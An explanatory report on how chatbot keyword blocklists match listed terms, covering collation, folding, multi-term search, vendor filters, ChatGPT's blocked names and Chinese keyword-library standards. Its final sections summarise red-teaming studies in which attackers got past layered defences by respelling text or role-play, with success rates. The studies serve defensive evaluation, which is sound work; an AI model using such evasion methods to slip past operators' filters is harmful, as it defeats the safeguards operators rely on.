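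Sorting usually follows the reader's language. The Unicode Consortium describes a German user who selects cities from O to P to add up their revenue. If the database uses Swedish order, in which ö comes after z, the selection leaves out every city that begins with Ö. The choice of language is less obvious for a filter, because the operator who wrote the list, the user who wrote the prompt and the model may not share one.

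### Unicode 18.0 and older tables

The Unicode Consortium released Unicode 18.0 on September 16, 2026, with 13,007 new characters. CLDR 49 followed on October 22 and ICU 79 on October 27. CLDR changed its full name to Common Locale Data & Rules.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode® 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026) lists the changes to collation. The largest change is for Seal and Jurchen, two historical scripts from China, whose characters get weights from a formula instead of individual table entries. The Consortium also added some missing Tibetan letter combinations, which CLDR already had, and defined the behaviour of two special code points. One lets a program join a surname and a forename in one string without comparing the end of one person's surname with the start of another's forename.

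The fourth change removed the shift-trimmed option, a variant of shifted that sorted "deluge" before "de luge". According to the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*, the standard had not previously recommended this option. None of these changes affects whether "carpark" equals "car park", and the normalisation forms did not change significantly.

Older tables remain in use. Kajiyama's *Proposal for Unicode 17 Support* describes a family of collations in the MySQL database still based on version 9.0 of the algorithm, from 2016, and proposes adding a new family for Unicode 17 while leaving the old one as it is. Conforming software has to state which version it uses, since weights and sometimes the order itself change between versions. Programs can't compare sort keys from different tables, because the same number may represent different letters.

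### Numbers

The basic algorithm compares digits one at a time and puts "A-123" before "A-21". CLDR has an optional setting, numeric ordering, that compares each run of decimal digits by its numeric value and so puts "A-21" first.

Numeric differences count at level 1, so 21 and 123 are unequal at every strength setting. They also take priority over letter case. Magoffin (2026) asked for help in *Collation with upper and numeric comparing in unexpected way* with a sort that combined numeric ordering with capitals first. Gillam replied that the numerical difference was probably outweighing the difference between "ID" and "id".

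With numeric ordering on, ICU drops leading zeros before it computes the weights, since they don't change a number's value. "7", "07" and "007" are therefore equal at strengths 1 to 3, while without numeric ordering they are all different. Other systems need not do the same. A page from SQLite, a database program, leaves open whether "x123y" and "x0123y" should be equal in a similar kind of sort. Whether a filter should ignore leading zeros depends on the term. A reader may take "room 07" as "room 7", but "agent 007" and "agent 7" are different names.

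Decimals cause a further problem because a point ends a run of digits. Numeric ordering treats "3.05" and "3.5" as equal because both contain the numbers 3 and 5. It treats "1.10" and "1.1" as different because 10 differs from 1, even though the decimal values are the same. These results make sense for software versions and numbered sections, where 1.10 comes after 1.9, but not for prices.

Commas separate runs of digits in the same way. With numeric ordering on, "5,000" contains the numbers 5 and 0, while "5000" contains one number. Ignoring punctuation doesn't join the runs, so the strings still differ. With numeric ordering off and the shifted setting on, the algorithm ignores the comma and compares the digits one by one, so it treats "5,000" and "5000" as equal. An operator may therefore have to choose between matching "5,000" with "5000" and matching "07" with "7".

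### Abbreviations and number words

Neither the Unicode table nor CLDR's version equates "7" with "seven" or "St." with "Saint". The digit 7 has one primary weight, while "seven" has one for each of its five letters. Lowering the strength can't make them equal, since even strength 1 compares every primary weight. "St." and "Saint" also remain unequal at every strength, because "St." has only two letters and "Saint" has five, even if the full stop is ignored.

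The Unicode Consortium leaves such matches to preprocessing, which changes the text before collation begins. Its examples include changing "McBeth" to "MacBeth", dropping "the", and expanding "St." to "Street" or "Saint" according to context. CLDR has rules for writing numbers as words in many languages, but they are for display, and collation doesn't use them. A filter could apply these rules before collation, but it would still have to determine whether "1776" is a year or a quantity.

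A custom tailoring could force the matches, but it would apply wherever the characters occurred. If a rule gave 7 the same elements as "seven", "17" would equal "1seven" instead of "seventeen". A rule that gave "st." the elements of "saint" would give "best." at the end of a sentence the same key as "besaint".

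## How a filter finds a listed term inside a message

A collation can determine whether "Car Park" equals "car park", but users usually write a listed term inside a sentence, such as "The car park is full". The filter has to find the term there, although its starting position and exact length aren't known in advance. That sentence has 20 characters, so it contains 210 stretches of consecutive characters, any of which could be the term.

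A filter can't generally find a term by searching for its sort key inside the message's sort key, because keys are arranged by level and the weights of a single word end up in several places. The matching text may also differ in length from the term. In Danish, a term spelled with "aa" can match shorter text spelled with "å", while ignored hyphens or spaces can make the matching text longer.

### The definition of a match

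The Unicode Consortium defines a match by its offsets, which number the positions between characters, starting with 0 before the first. In "abcd", the stretch from offset 1 to offset 3 is "bc". A term P has a match in a message Q from offset s to offset e if both of these conditions hold:

- The collation gives P and the stretch Q[s,e] the same sort key.
- The offsets s and e both satisfy a boundary condition, which is a test of where a match may start and end.

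In "The car park is full", the term "car park" has a match from offset 4 to offset 12.

The boundary condition is a setting that controls where a match may start and end. Without a boundary condition, a match may start and end anywhere, even in the middle of a word, which makes it a substring match. A whole-character condition stops a match from including a letter without its accent. It can also protect letter combinations, so that "bac" doesn't match inside "bach" in a language where "ch" counts as one letter. A whole-word condition requires both ends to fall at word boundaries as well. In the copy of ICU that Apple publishes, the search function rejects any match that starts or ends in the wrong place and looks for another.

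This definition misses matches in a few strings. Suppose a message contains an A with one ring below it and another above. Software may store the two rings in either order. If the lower ring comes first, no stretch of the message equals "Å", although an equivalent version of the message contains a stretch that does. The Consortium defines a looser "canonical match" to cover such cases, but considers it rarely necessary.

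### Where a match begins and ends

When a collation ignores punctuation, one occurrence of a term can match at several pairs of start and end offsets. The term "abc" matches "abc", "abc-" and "-abc-", because the hyphens add nothing to the key. The Unicode Consortium defines three ways to choose among these matches. Suppose the listed term is "Yahoo!", the collation ignores spaces and punctuation, and the message is: We use "Yahoo!" daily.

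| Type of match | Stretch | Ignored characters at the ends |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Yahoo | none |
| Medial | Yahoo! | only those that the term also has |
| Maximal | "Yahoo!" with its quotation marks and the spaces around them | all |

The choice of match type makes no difference to a filter that only blocks or passes messages, since a message that contains one type of match contains all three. It matters when the filter masks the term, because masking the minimal match leaves a stray exclamation mark and masking the maximal match removes the spaces between words.

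The Consortium says medial matches usually fit users' expectations best, but ICU describes its search service as implementing only minimal matches. With a Danish collation, the minimal match for "baad" in "a--båd--man" is "båd", without the hyphens.

A boundary condition can rule out the shortest match. If the collation ignores accents and the message contains "abç", with the cedilla stored as a separate code point, the shortest match for "abc" ends between the c and its cedilla. A boundary condition that requires whole characters extends the match to include the cedilla.

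### Asymmetric search

If two strings have equal sort keys, a search for either one finds the other, which is not always what people want. The Unicode Consortium calls a search asymmetric if "cote" finds "côte" but "côte" does not find "cote". A character is "unmarked" at a level if it has the lowest weight there, so plain "e" is unmarked for accents and small "r" is unmarked for case. An unmarked character in the query matches both marked and unmarked versions of that character, while a marked one matches only versions with the same mark.

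In a filter, the listed term is the query. At strength 3, the Consortium's example gives these results:

| Listed term | Matches include |
|---|---|
| resume | resume, Resume, RESUME, résumé, Résumé, RÉSUMÉ |
| Resume | Resume, RESUME, Résumé, RÉSUMÉ |
| résumé | résumé, Résumé, RÉSUMÉ |
| Résumé | Résumé, RÉSUMÉ |

An operator who wants the widest coverage should therefore list terms in unaccented lowercase letters. Listing "résumé" matches the noun for the document and not the verb "resume", but it misses the noun when it is written without accents, as many English speakers write it.

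No sort key can produce this one-way relation, so a program has to compare the weights one position at a time. Wherever the term has the lowest weight, the program has to accept any weight in the message.

### Collation folding

Ordinary search programs are very fast, but they compare characters exactly. Collation folding lets a filter use them and still match strings the collation treats as equal. It replaces every string with a single representative of its group of equal strings, so two strings have the same folded form if and only if they match under the collation. For example, a Danish folding gives "Gård" and "gaard" the same form, and a folding at strength 1 turns both "Resume" and "résumé" into "resume".

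The procedure starts by converting the text to NFD, the form that separates letters from accents. At each point in the text, it then finds the longest match in a replacement table and substitutes the result. The Danish table replaces A with a, and å with aa. Characters that the chosen strength ignores normally disappear. If the settings ignore case, spaces and punctuation, "The Car-Park is full" becomes "thecarparkisfull" and the listed term becomes "carpark", which an exact search finds. The operator folds the list once, and the filter folds each message as it arrives.

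Folded strings are usually much shorter than sort keys and people can read them, but they are useless for sorting. Deleting characters during folding can also cause errors. In Slovak, an invisible formatting character between "c" and "h" shows that they are two letters rather than the single letter "ch". A folding that deletes this character makes the two cases equal, although the collation treats them as different.

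Programmers can't always get folding ready-made. The Unicode Consortium's *Collation folding*, a 2023 request to add the operation to ICU, describes early work that needed about 750 kilobytes of data to cover all the languages with special search rules. Contributors were still discussing how to handle letter combinations that other characters interrupt.

Case folding is simpler, but some programming languages were late to add it. Java's developers added Unicode case folding in December 2025. Before that, according to Shen (2025) in *Add String Unicode Case-Folding Support*, programmers relied on methods such as `equalsIgnoreCase`, which can't turn one character into several and so, like Python's `lower`, can't match "Straße" with "STRASSE". Collation at strength 2 can't match them either, because it treats the difference between ß and "ss" like a difference in accent. The Unicode Consortium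 suggests treating it like a difference in case when using collation for matching.

### From folded text back to the message

Folding can change the length of a text. "Straße" grows from six characters to seven, and "car-park" shrinks from eight to seven. A filter that masks terms, or shows them to a human reviewer, needs their positions in the original message, so it has to record where each folded character came from. The file *casemap.h* in Apple's copy of ICU describes a case-folding function that can record its edits for the caller.

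The record also reveals some false matches. The German word "Gruß" (greeting) folds to "gruss" because ß becomes "ss". If the list contains "Grus", the name of a constellation, an exact search matches it to the first four letters of "gruss". In the original message, that match ends partway through the ß, so a filter that accepts only whole-character matches rejects it.

Asymmetric search can use the same record. The filter first finds candidates in text folded to remove accents and capitals, then checks the marks in the original characters.

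### Searching for every term at once

A blocklist may contain thousands of terms. Searching for each one separately takes time proportional to the number of terms times the length of the message. *Efficient String Matching* (Aho and Corasick, 1975) describes a finite-state machine that finds every term in a single pass through the message. The machine compares characters exactly, so a filter that ignores case or accents has to fold the text first.

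The machine consists of states, each of which records how much of a term the latest characters have spelled. Their example has four terms: "he", "she", "his" and "hers". Building the machine takes three steps:

1. Add the terms to a tree, one letter at a time, so that terms with the same beginning share states. "He" and "hers" share the states "h" and "he".
2. Give each state a fallback, which is the longest shorter ending of its letters that also begins a term. The fallback of "she" is "he".
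3. Attach to each state every term that ends there. "She" ends with "he", so that state reports both.

| State | Fallback | Terms reported |
|---|---|---|
| h | start | |
| he | start | he |
| her | start | |
| hers | s | hers |
| hi | start | |
| his | s | his |
| s | start | |
| sh | h | |
| she | he | she, he |

The machine then reads the message one character at a time. If the next character continues the current state, the machine moves forward. If not, it moves to the fallback and tries the same character again, until it can move forward or has returned to the start. Here it reads "ushers":

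| Character | New state | Terms found |
|---|---|---|
| u | start | |
| s | s | |
| h | sh | |
| e | she | she, he |
| r | her, after falling back to "he" | |
| s | hers | hers |

When the machine reads "r" after "she", no term begins with "sher", so it falls back to the "he" it has already read. It never has to reread any of the message.

The filter makes fewer than 2n moves on a message of n characters, however many terms the list contains. Each character causes exactly one ordinary move, which lengthens the current state by at most one letter. Each fallback shortens it by at least one letter, so there can't be more fallbacks than letters gained. "Ushers", for example, takes six ordinary moves and one fallback. Reporting the matches takes extra time if many terms end at the same place.

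Building the machine takes time proportional to the total length of the terms. Another version works out the next state for every possible character in advance, so the search needs no fallbacks. cp-algorithms' *Aho-Corasick*, a programming tutorial, gives this version's building time as O(mk), where m is the total length of the terms and k is the size of the alphabet. That takes little time for 26 letters but much more for all of Unicode. Aho and Corasick expected removing fallbacks to save little time, because the machine usually spends most of its time in the start state, which has none.

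They compared the machine with an older program that searched for each keyword separately:

| Number of keywords | Older program, hours of computer time | New program, hours of computer time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| 24 | 1.27 | 0.21 |

With 60% more keywords, the older program took about 61% longer and the new one about 17% longer. Two runs are a limited test, but the results fit the theory, and an operator who lists "carpark" as a second spelling of "car park" adds almost no search time.

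### The cost of ignoring spaces

Deleting spaces joins every word to the next, so a listed term can appear across two words unrelated to it. Suppose the list contains "pear" and a user writes "We hope around ten people will come". The folded text begins "wehopearoundten", which contains "pear". A longer term such as "car park" causes fewer false matches, but a filter that ignores spaces will still find it in "the carp Arkansas anglers catch".

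A term with m letters has m − 1 gaps between them, and each gap may or may not contain a space. Even with at most one space per gap, the term can be spaced in 2^(m−1) ways, and folding makes them all equal. "Carpark" can be spaced in 64 ways, of which ordinary writers use only "carpark" and "car park".

The filter can recover the lost word boundaries from its record of positions. In the original message, the match for "pear" starts in the middle of "hope", and the match for "car park" ends in the middle of "Arkansas". A whole-word condition rejects both. It still accepts "carp ark", and "to get her" when the list contains "together", because these matches start and end at word boundaries.

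A narrower rule would let a message omit spaces from a listed term but not add new ones. The listed term "car park" would then match "carpark" but not "carp ark", and "together" would not match "to get her". The rule works like listing each phrase a second time without its spaces, so an operator who lists only "carpark" will still miss "car park".

### The Scunthorpe problem

Substring matching makes mistakes even when the filter doesn't match across spaces. The best-known example is the English town of Scunthorpe. The second to fifth letters of its name spell an obscenity. RISKS Digest (1996), an online forum about the hazards of computers, described what happened when a resident, Doug Blackie, tried to register with the internet provider AOL. The registration program rejected the town's name but accepted "Sconthorpe". People now use "Scunthorpe problem" for any case where a filter finds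 a listed term inside an innocent word.

The problem outlasted AOL's program. The Independent's *Facebook bans users from promoting posts with the word ‘Scunthorpe’ in them* reports that the band October Drift had the same problem when advertising concerts. Facebook seemed to allow the posts on appeal, but last-minute ones tended to appear only after the concert. In 2020, Twitter's pornography filter kept the name of Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser, off its list of trending topics. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* quotes a newspaper report that misspellings of his surname trended instead.

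Whole-word matching prevents most of these errors. Language Log's *Taboo toponymy* contrasts it with substring search, which it says is used "much more dangerously". But the letters around a term are often just an ending, and whole-word matching misses these forms. In BrandBastion's *Using Keyword Blockers to Auto-Hide Content*, a guide to a comment-moderation tool, a substring rule for "war" also hides "forward", but one for "scam" usefully catches "scammer".

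The next table compares four rules for finding the listed term "car park". All four ignore case. A reader would say that the first three messages contain the term.

| Message | Substring, spaces count | Whole word, spaces count | Substring, spaces ignored | Whole word, spaces ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the car park is full | match | match | match | match |
| the carpark is full | miss | miss | match | match |
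| two car parks | match | miss | match | miss |
| Oscar parked outside | false match | no match | false match | no match |
| the carp Arkansas anglers catch | no match | no match | false match | no match |
| a carp ark | no match | no match | false match | false match |

The substring rule that ignores spaces is the only one that finds all three real matches, but it also wrongly matches all three harmless messages. Only the whole-word rule that counts spaces avoids false matches, and it misses two of the real ones. Counting spaces doesn't stop a substring rule from matching "Oscar parked", which contains "car park" with the space in the right place.

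In the 1970s, Aho and Corasick's library program let users decide separately whether a keyword had to begin or end at a word boundary, so that "ion" would find "ions" but not "motion". If "car park" needs a boundary only at its beginning, the filter finds "car parks" and ignores "Oscar parked". But it also matches the ordinary sentence "I saw your car parked outside", so listing the plural separately is safer for this term.

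Whole-word matching works less well in languages that form long compounds. A German whole-word filter that lists "Parkplatz" (car park) misses "Parkplatzgebühr" (parking fee), and speakers can form new compounds faster than an operator can list them. In Chinese and Thai, which don't normally put spaces between words, a program needs a dictionary or a statistical model to find the word boundaries.

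### Streamed replies

Many chatbots show a reply while the model is still producing it. The software sends the text in chunks, and a chunk can end in the middle of a word. If one chunk is "The car pa" and the next is "rk is full", a filter that searches each chunk separately misses "car park".

The Aho-Corasick machine can avoid this by carrying only its state from one chunk to the next. Aho and Corasick show that after each character, the state is the longest ending of the text so far that also begins a term, so the filter can discard the earlier text. After "The car pa", the state is "car pa", and the next two characters complete the term.

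By then the user may already have seen most of it. To prevent that, the filter can hold back the characters that the current state represents and release everything before them. No later match can begin in the released text, because the state would then have been longer. With "car park" as the only term, the filter handles a harmless reply like this:

| Chunk | State afterwards | Text released |
|---|---|---|
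| The car pa | car pa | "The " |
| int is dry | start | "car paint is dry" |

If the second chunk had been "rk is full", the filter would have found the term before releasing any of it. For an eight-character term, the filter never has to hold back more than seven characters while it waits, so the delay is usually too short to notice.

To match whole words, a filter must check the character after a term before it reports a match. If a chunk ends in "car park", the next chunk may start with an "s" that makes it "car parks". The filter must also store whether the character before the term was part of a word.

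Folding needs its own memory because the filter can't fold the last letter of a chunk until it has seen the next character. For example, a chunk may end with "a" and the next may begin with a combining ring, which a Danish folding should turn into "aa". If the filter ignores spaces and punctuation, the text it holds back can be longer than the term, since any number of ignored characters may lie between two letters. When the reply ends, the filter treats the end as a boundary, makes its last check and releases whatever remains.

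## What deployed blocklists say they match

An operator who rents a filter from a cloud company usually can't read its code, so has to learn from the manual whether "carpark" will match "car park". The manuals explain in detail how to create a list and attach it to a chatbot, but most describe the matching rule in only a few words.

### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon Bedrock's word filters block words and phrases by "exact match". According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, each entry can have up to three words. Operators can also switch on a list of profanities that AWS maintains. An entry can apply to prompts, replies or both, and it can block the message or only report the match. Reporting lets an operator look for false matches before turning on blocking.

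AWS doesn't define "exact". The word could mean a comparison of code points, which would miss "Car Park". It could also distinguish the word filter from Bedrock's topic filters, which don't depend on particular words. If so, the word filter might still ignore case. Not every vendor uses "exact" to mean case-sensitive. Stream's *Filters*, a manual from a company that sells chat and moderation software, describes the word filter as "Exact word matching (case-insensitive)".

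Microsoft offers blocklists in two places. One is Azure AI Content Safety, where a blocklist supplements classifiers that judge whether a text is harmful. When a term matches, the service reports which one, and the operator can set the service to skip the classifiers. Microsoft's instructions for adding terms include size limits but no rule for when a term matches.

The other blocklists work with OpenAI's models on Azure. The operator marks each entry as an exact match or a regular expression and applies the list to prompts or replies. Microsoft does not define "exact" here either. It labels the feature a preview in the older version of its Foundry portal.

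A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings, so it lets the operator write the matching rule. Here is one for "car park":

`(?i)\bcar[ -]?parks?\b`

`(?i)` ignores case, and each `\b` requires a word boundary. Between the two words, `[ -]?` allows a space, a hyphen or nothing, and `s?` allows a plural. The pattern matches "Car Park", "car-park" and "CARPARKS" but not "carp ark" or "Oscar parked". It also wrongly matches "car parks" in "the car parks itself", where "parks" is a verb.

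Notation varies between systems. Stream documents both `(?i)` and `\b`, while Microsoft's instructions include neither. Stream allows 100 patterns per filter, each up to 60 characters long, and can reject any pattern that matches at least half of a built-in sample of texts. This check would stop a pattern that blocks nearly everything but not one that wrongly blocks one in ten messages.

### Google

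Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, has two settings for matching banned phrases. Google Cloud's *Configure the assistant* gives the example of a list that contains "Hello". The substring setting rejects both "Hello world" and "Helloworld", while the word-boundary setting rejects only "Hello world".

Google also gives programmers an option to ignore accents, so that "cafe" matches "café". Google doesn't mention a one-way setting like asymmetric search, so a listed "résumé" may also match the verb "resume".

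CX Agent Studio, Google's tool for building customer-service chatbots, has a similar blocklist. Operators can choose to match whole words, any mention (substrings) or regular expressions. In its reference for programmers, Google Cloud defines substring matching as "character by character" and whole-word matching as requiring a word delimiter on each side of the term. Operators can keep separate lists for users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and Google Cloud again offers to ignore accents. It is unclear from these descriptions whether "Hello" matches "hello" in either product.

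### Services with more detailed rules

Stream gives the fullest account. Its word filter ignores case and any punctuation next to a word, so a listed "dogs" matches "Dogs, are great". It matches whole words unless the operator chooses otherwise, so "house" doesn't match "lighthouse". Before matching, Stream removes invisible characters such as zero-width spaces. Four further options are off by default or need switching on:

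| Option | Example |
|---|---|
| Digits and symbols as letters | "d0g" matches "dog" |
| Singular and plural | "houses" matches "house" |
| Lookalike letters | Cyrillic "а" matches Latin "a" |
| Substring matching | a term matches inside a longer word |

Reading digits as letters can cause false matches, because some digits are meant as digits. If the option turns every 0 into "o" and every 3 into "e", "room T03" contains the word "toe". Stream's plural examples are all single words, so they don't show how the plural option handles phrases such as "car park".

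Ingenious, a chatbot platform, has a similar rule with fewer options. According to *Denied words*, its filter ignores case and punctuation and rejects partial matches, so "crypto" matches "CRYPTO" and "crypto!" but not "cryptography". The rule doesn't specify whether the filter deletes a hyphen or replaces it with a space, as the NISO filing rules do. Deleting the hyphen turns "car-park" into "carpark", while replacing it gives "car park", so an operator who lists only one of these can't tell whether "car-park" will match.

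PromptGate, which passes requests from an application to a model, matches substrings and ignores case. In PromptGate's *Keyword Blocklist*, "foo" matches "foobar", and operators who want to match whole words have to use a regular expression in a different filter.

Toolkits for programmers often leave the matching to other software. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail gives programmers a single interface to several filters. Its guide *Custom Blocklists with Azure Content Safety* describes creating the list in Microsoft's service, so readers can't tell from any-guardrail's code how the terms match. Cloudera's *Guardrail categories* describes content filters that use Python's regular expressions and Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal data. Python's regular expressions can ignore case but, like Python's `lower`, can't match "strasse" with "Straße".

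An extension for the Otoroshi gateway checks whether messages contain listed pieces of text. Cloud APIM's *Prompt contains guardrail* gives "contains_all" as the default operation. An operator who wants a blocklist has to change it to "contains_none".

Some lists of "prohibited phrases" involve no string matching. Weav puts the list in the instructions sent to the model with every request and relies on the model to avoid the phrases. The model may well treat "carpark" as "car park", but no separate program checks its output for the prohibited phrases.

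### Which variations the vendors document

The next table compares these products on six kinds of variation from earlier sections. The examples are "carpark" for "car park" (spaces), "Car Park" (case), "car park!" (punctuation), "café" for "cafe" (accents), "St." for "Saint" (abbreviations) and "7" for "seven" (numerals). "Covered" means the vendor's rule or example includes the variation, and "option" means the operator has to select it. "Not documented" means the vendor's description doesn't establish whether the filter makes the match.

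| Product | Spaces | Case | Punctuation | Accents | Abbreviations | Numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented |
| Azure AI Content Safety | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented |
| Azure OpenAI, exact match | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented | not documented |
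| Gemini Enterprise | not documented | not documented | covered (option) | covered (option) | not documented | not documented |
| CX Agent Studio | not documented | not documented | covered (option) | covered (option) | not documented | not documented |
| Stream | not documented | covered | covered | not documented | not documented | not documented |
| Ingenious | not documented | covered | covered | not documented | not documented | not documented |
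| PromptGate | not documented | covered | covered | not documented | not documented | not documented |

Google and PromptGate are marked "covered" for punctuation because a substring rule finds a term regardless of the characters next to it. No cell is marked "not covered". The only match failures these vendors describe involve longer words, such as "lighthouse".

The gaps for abbreviations and numerals are unsurprising, since Unicode collation doesn't make those matches either and libraries stopped trying to. It is more surprising that none of the eight descriptions specifies whether the blocklist ignores spaces, since letter-by-letter filing and the shifted setting both equate "carpark" with "car park", as many readers would.

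An operator can test whether a blocklist entry matches text with the space removed by listing "car park" and sending "carpark". For its OpenAI blocklists, Microsoft recommends waiting about five minutes after adding a term and then testing. A test shows only how the filter behaves that day, and a vendor can change an undocumented rule without contradicting its manual.

### Why listing every spelling fails

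Listing every spelling of a term generally can't make up for a matching rule that is too narrow or unknown, because there are too many spellings. Each of the seven letters in "carpark" can be upper or lower case, which gives 2⁷ = 128 case patterns. The six gaps between the letters give 64 spacing patterns, as the previous section showed, so this one term can be written as 128 × 64 = 8,192 different strings.

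A term with n letters has 2^(2n−1) such strings, so each extra letter multiplies the number by four. "Restaurant", with ten letters, has 524,288. If each gap in "carpark" can hold a space, a hyphen or nothing, there are 3⁶ = 729 patterns instead of 64, and 93,312 strings in all.

Vendors limit both the number of entries and their length. The smallest limit below is from Boomi's *Configuring guardrails*, a manual for software that businesses use to build AI agents:

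| Product | Number of entries | Longest entry |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 10,000 | 3 words |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 10,000 across all lists | 128 characters |
| Azure OpenAI | 10,000 per list | 1,000 characters |
| Stream | 10,000 per list, 200,000 in total | 40 characters |
| Boomi | 100 per guardrail | 50 characters |

Listing one term in all its case and spacing patterns would take 8,192 strings, or 82% of a list of 10,000. Bedrock would accept only 2,816 of them, because it allows at most three words per entry and only 22 of the 64 spacing patterns have two spaces or fewer.

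Most of these strings never occur in ordinary writing, so an operator could list just the likely ones. For "car park" there are about 11: four with a space ("car park", "Car park", "Car Park" and "CAR PARK"), the same four with a hyphen, and "carpark", "Carpark" and "CARPARK". At that rate, a list of 10,000 entries would cover about 900 terms, and Boomi's list would cover nine. Including plurals would halve those numbers.

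A filter that ignores case needs only three entries for the same 11 strings, so the list can hold over 3,000 terms. If the vendor doesn't say whether the filter ignores case, the operator can't tell whether the other 8 entries are necessary. A single regular expression for "car park" matches 1,152 strings: 384 singulars, from 128 case patterns and three ways of joining the words, and 768 plurals, whose extra letter doubles the number of case patterns. But someone has to write and test a regular expression for each term.

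Longer lists also give people more chances to make mistakes. Boomi's sample list of blocked phrases includes "statue of limitations", a misspelling of the legal term "statute of limitations", so an exact-match filter would miss the correct spelling.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". It displayed an error message and ended the chat. 404 Media found that the names of two law professors, "Jonathan Zittrain" and "Jonathan Turley", had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) added Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza to the list.

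Ars Technica attributed the errors to a hard-coded filter that checks the model's output before the user receives it. The names caused no errors for programmers who used OpenAI's models through its API, which suggests that the filter was in the software around ChatGPT, not in the model. 404 Media reported that typing a name anywhere in a prompt caused the error. An output filter could explain this if the reply repeated the name, but it could also mean that OpenAI checked prompts.

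The first name on the list was probably that of Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false statements by ChatGPT. In 2023, the company agreed to filter out those statements. According to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and the company removed the block within days. The other names still caused errors when the article appeared.

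OpenAI did not publish the matching rule, so outsiders could only experiment. Felton (2024), in *ChatGPT Won't Say The Name "David Mayer"*, reported that ChatGPT repeated "David Meyer" and other spellings normally. "Meyer" counts as a miss if it is read as a typing error for "Mayer", but not if it is read as a different surname. Matching "Meyer" would have extended the block to everyone called David Meyer.

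The filter affected too many people even without looser matching. Ars Technica pointed out that hundreds or thousands of people may be named David Mayer, and that a teacher with a student of that name couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. A better comparison rule wouldn't have helped, because the string in each case was exactly the listed term.

The New York Times describes an earlier case of the same problem, involving a theatre professor in Manchester named David Mayer. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used Mayer's name as an alias, and the coincidence disrupted the professor's travel, payments and academic correspondence until his death in 2023. OpenAI would not say whether the two cases were connected.

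### China's keyword libraries

Chinese standards treat keyword lists as a basic safety measure for chatbots. TC260, the country's technical committee for cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) in 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard based on it, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025.

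Both documents set a minimum of 10,000 keywords for a provider's library, with updates at least once a week. The library should include at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks under the heading of "socialist core values", such as promoting terrorism or spreading false information, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the provider decides how to distribute the other 7,500.

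The figure of 10,000 keywords is guidance rather than a requirement. In the 2024 document, a library "shall" be comprehensive but "should" have 10,000 keywords. TC260 explains that "should" marks a recommendation, which doesn't affect the overall result of a safety assessment. The 2025 standard puts the figure in an appendix labelled "for reference", though its main text requires providers to check users' input with keywords, classifiers and other means. For models that run on a user's own device, it also requires replies to be reviewed with technologies such as keyword libraries. A draft companion standard on training data, translated into English by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, requires the minimums for each risk but only recommends the total of 10,000.

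Neither TC260-003 nor GB/T 45654-2025 specifies a matching rule or whether two spellings count as two keywords. With 11 spellings per English term, a library of 10,000 entries would hold about 900 different terms. Chinese has no capital letters and normally no spaces, but the same word can still be written in different ways. "Car park" is 停车场 in simplified characters and 停車場 in traditional ones. The middle characters have different code points, and neither normalisation nor case folding equates them, so a provider that compares characters exactly needs both entries.

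Under the 2024 document, a provider must take measures such as suspending service to a user who enters prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets the provider set these limits but requires it to announce them. If a provider counted keyword matches without further review, someone who repeated a harmless phrase that matched a keyword could lose access.

Misses, however, can improve a provider's test results. One assessment in the 2024 document requires the provider to put at least 1,000 test questions to the model and search the replies for keywords. At least 90% of the replies must be free of the listed risks. A keyword library that misses more terms flags fewer bad replies, which raises the score. Two separate checks with the same threshold, one by people and one by a classifier, limit how much a provider can benefit from a poor library.

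## Tests of keyword filters on respelled terms

Few researchers have measured how often a keyword filter misses a listed term because it was respelled. The closest studies either test a filter together with other defences or test whether a model understands respelled text when no filter is present.

### A competition on layered defences

In 2024, the machine-learning security conference SaTML held a competition in which entrants tried to extract a secret from a protected chatbot. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis (Maloyan, 2026), analyses the results. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and had three layers of defence: instructions to the model, a Python filter, and a second filter that used a language model. In a controlled experiment on the competition data, about 90% of attempts succeeded against undefended models and 15–25% succeeded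 against models with all three layers.

Maloyan sorts the successful attempts into four classes. Three change how text is written, and the thesis concludes that normalising the input before filtering counters all three. The fourth misleads the model through the meaning of the request, so normalising the text has no effect on it. It also doesn't count as a miss here, because the message need not contain a listed term.

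The 15–25% is the combined result of three layers, so it doesn't give the Python filter's own miss rate. Maloyan doesn't report success rates with and without normalisation, or how much harmless text the filters blocked. The thesis generally uses 50 prompts per condition but doesn't give a separate count for the competition result.

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are also old models, released in 2022 and 2023. Maloyan found that more elaborate requests worked on the more capable models because those models handled code and complex instructions better. If newer models also recognise more spellings of a term, an operator who upgrades the model without changing the filter could see more misses.

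### A blocklist tested on two models

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) compares seven open-weight models from five developers but tests a keyword filter on only two of them, with 20 harmful prompts each. The filter's nine regular expressions match phrases typical of attempts to manipulate a model, not the names of harmful subjects.

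| Model | Successful prompts without filter | Successful prompts with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10 of 20 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |

These success rates may understate the filter's miss rate, because a model may refuse a prompt that the filter let through. Both models received the same 20 prompts through the same filter, so at least 7 of the prompts must have passed it. Half of the prompts relied on role-play instead of respelling, and the results don't separate the two kinds. The researchers sampled only one reply per prompt, so a difference of three or four successes could be due to chance.

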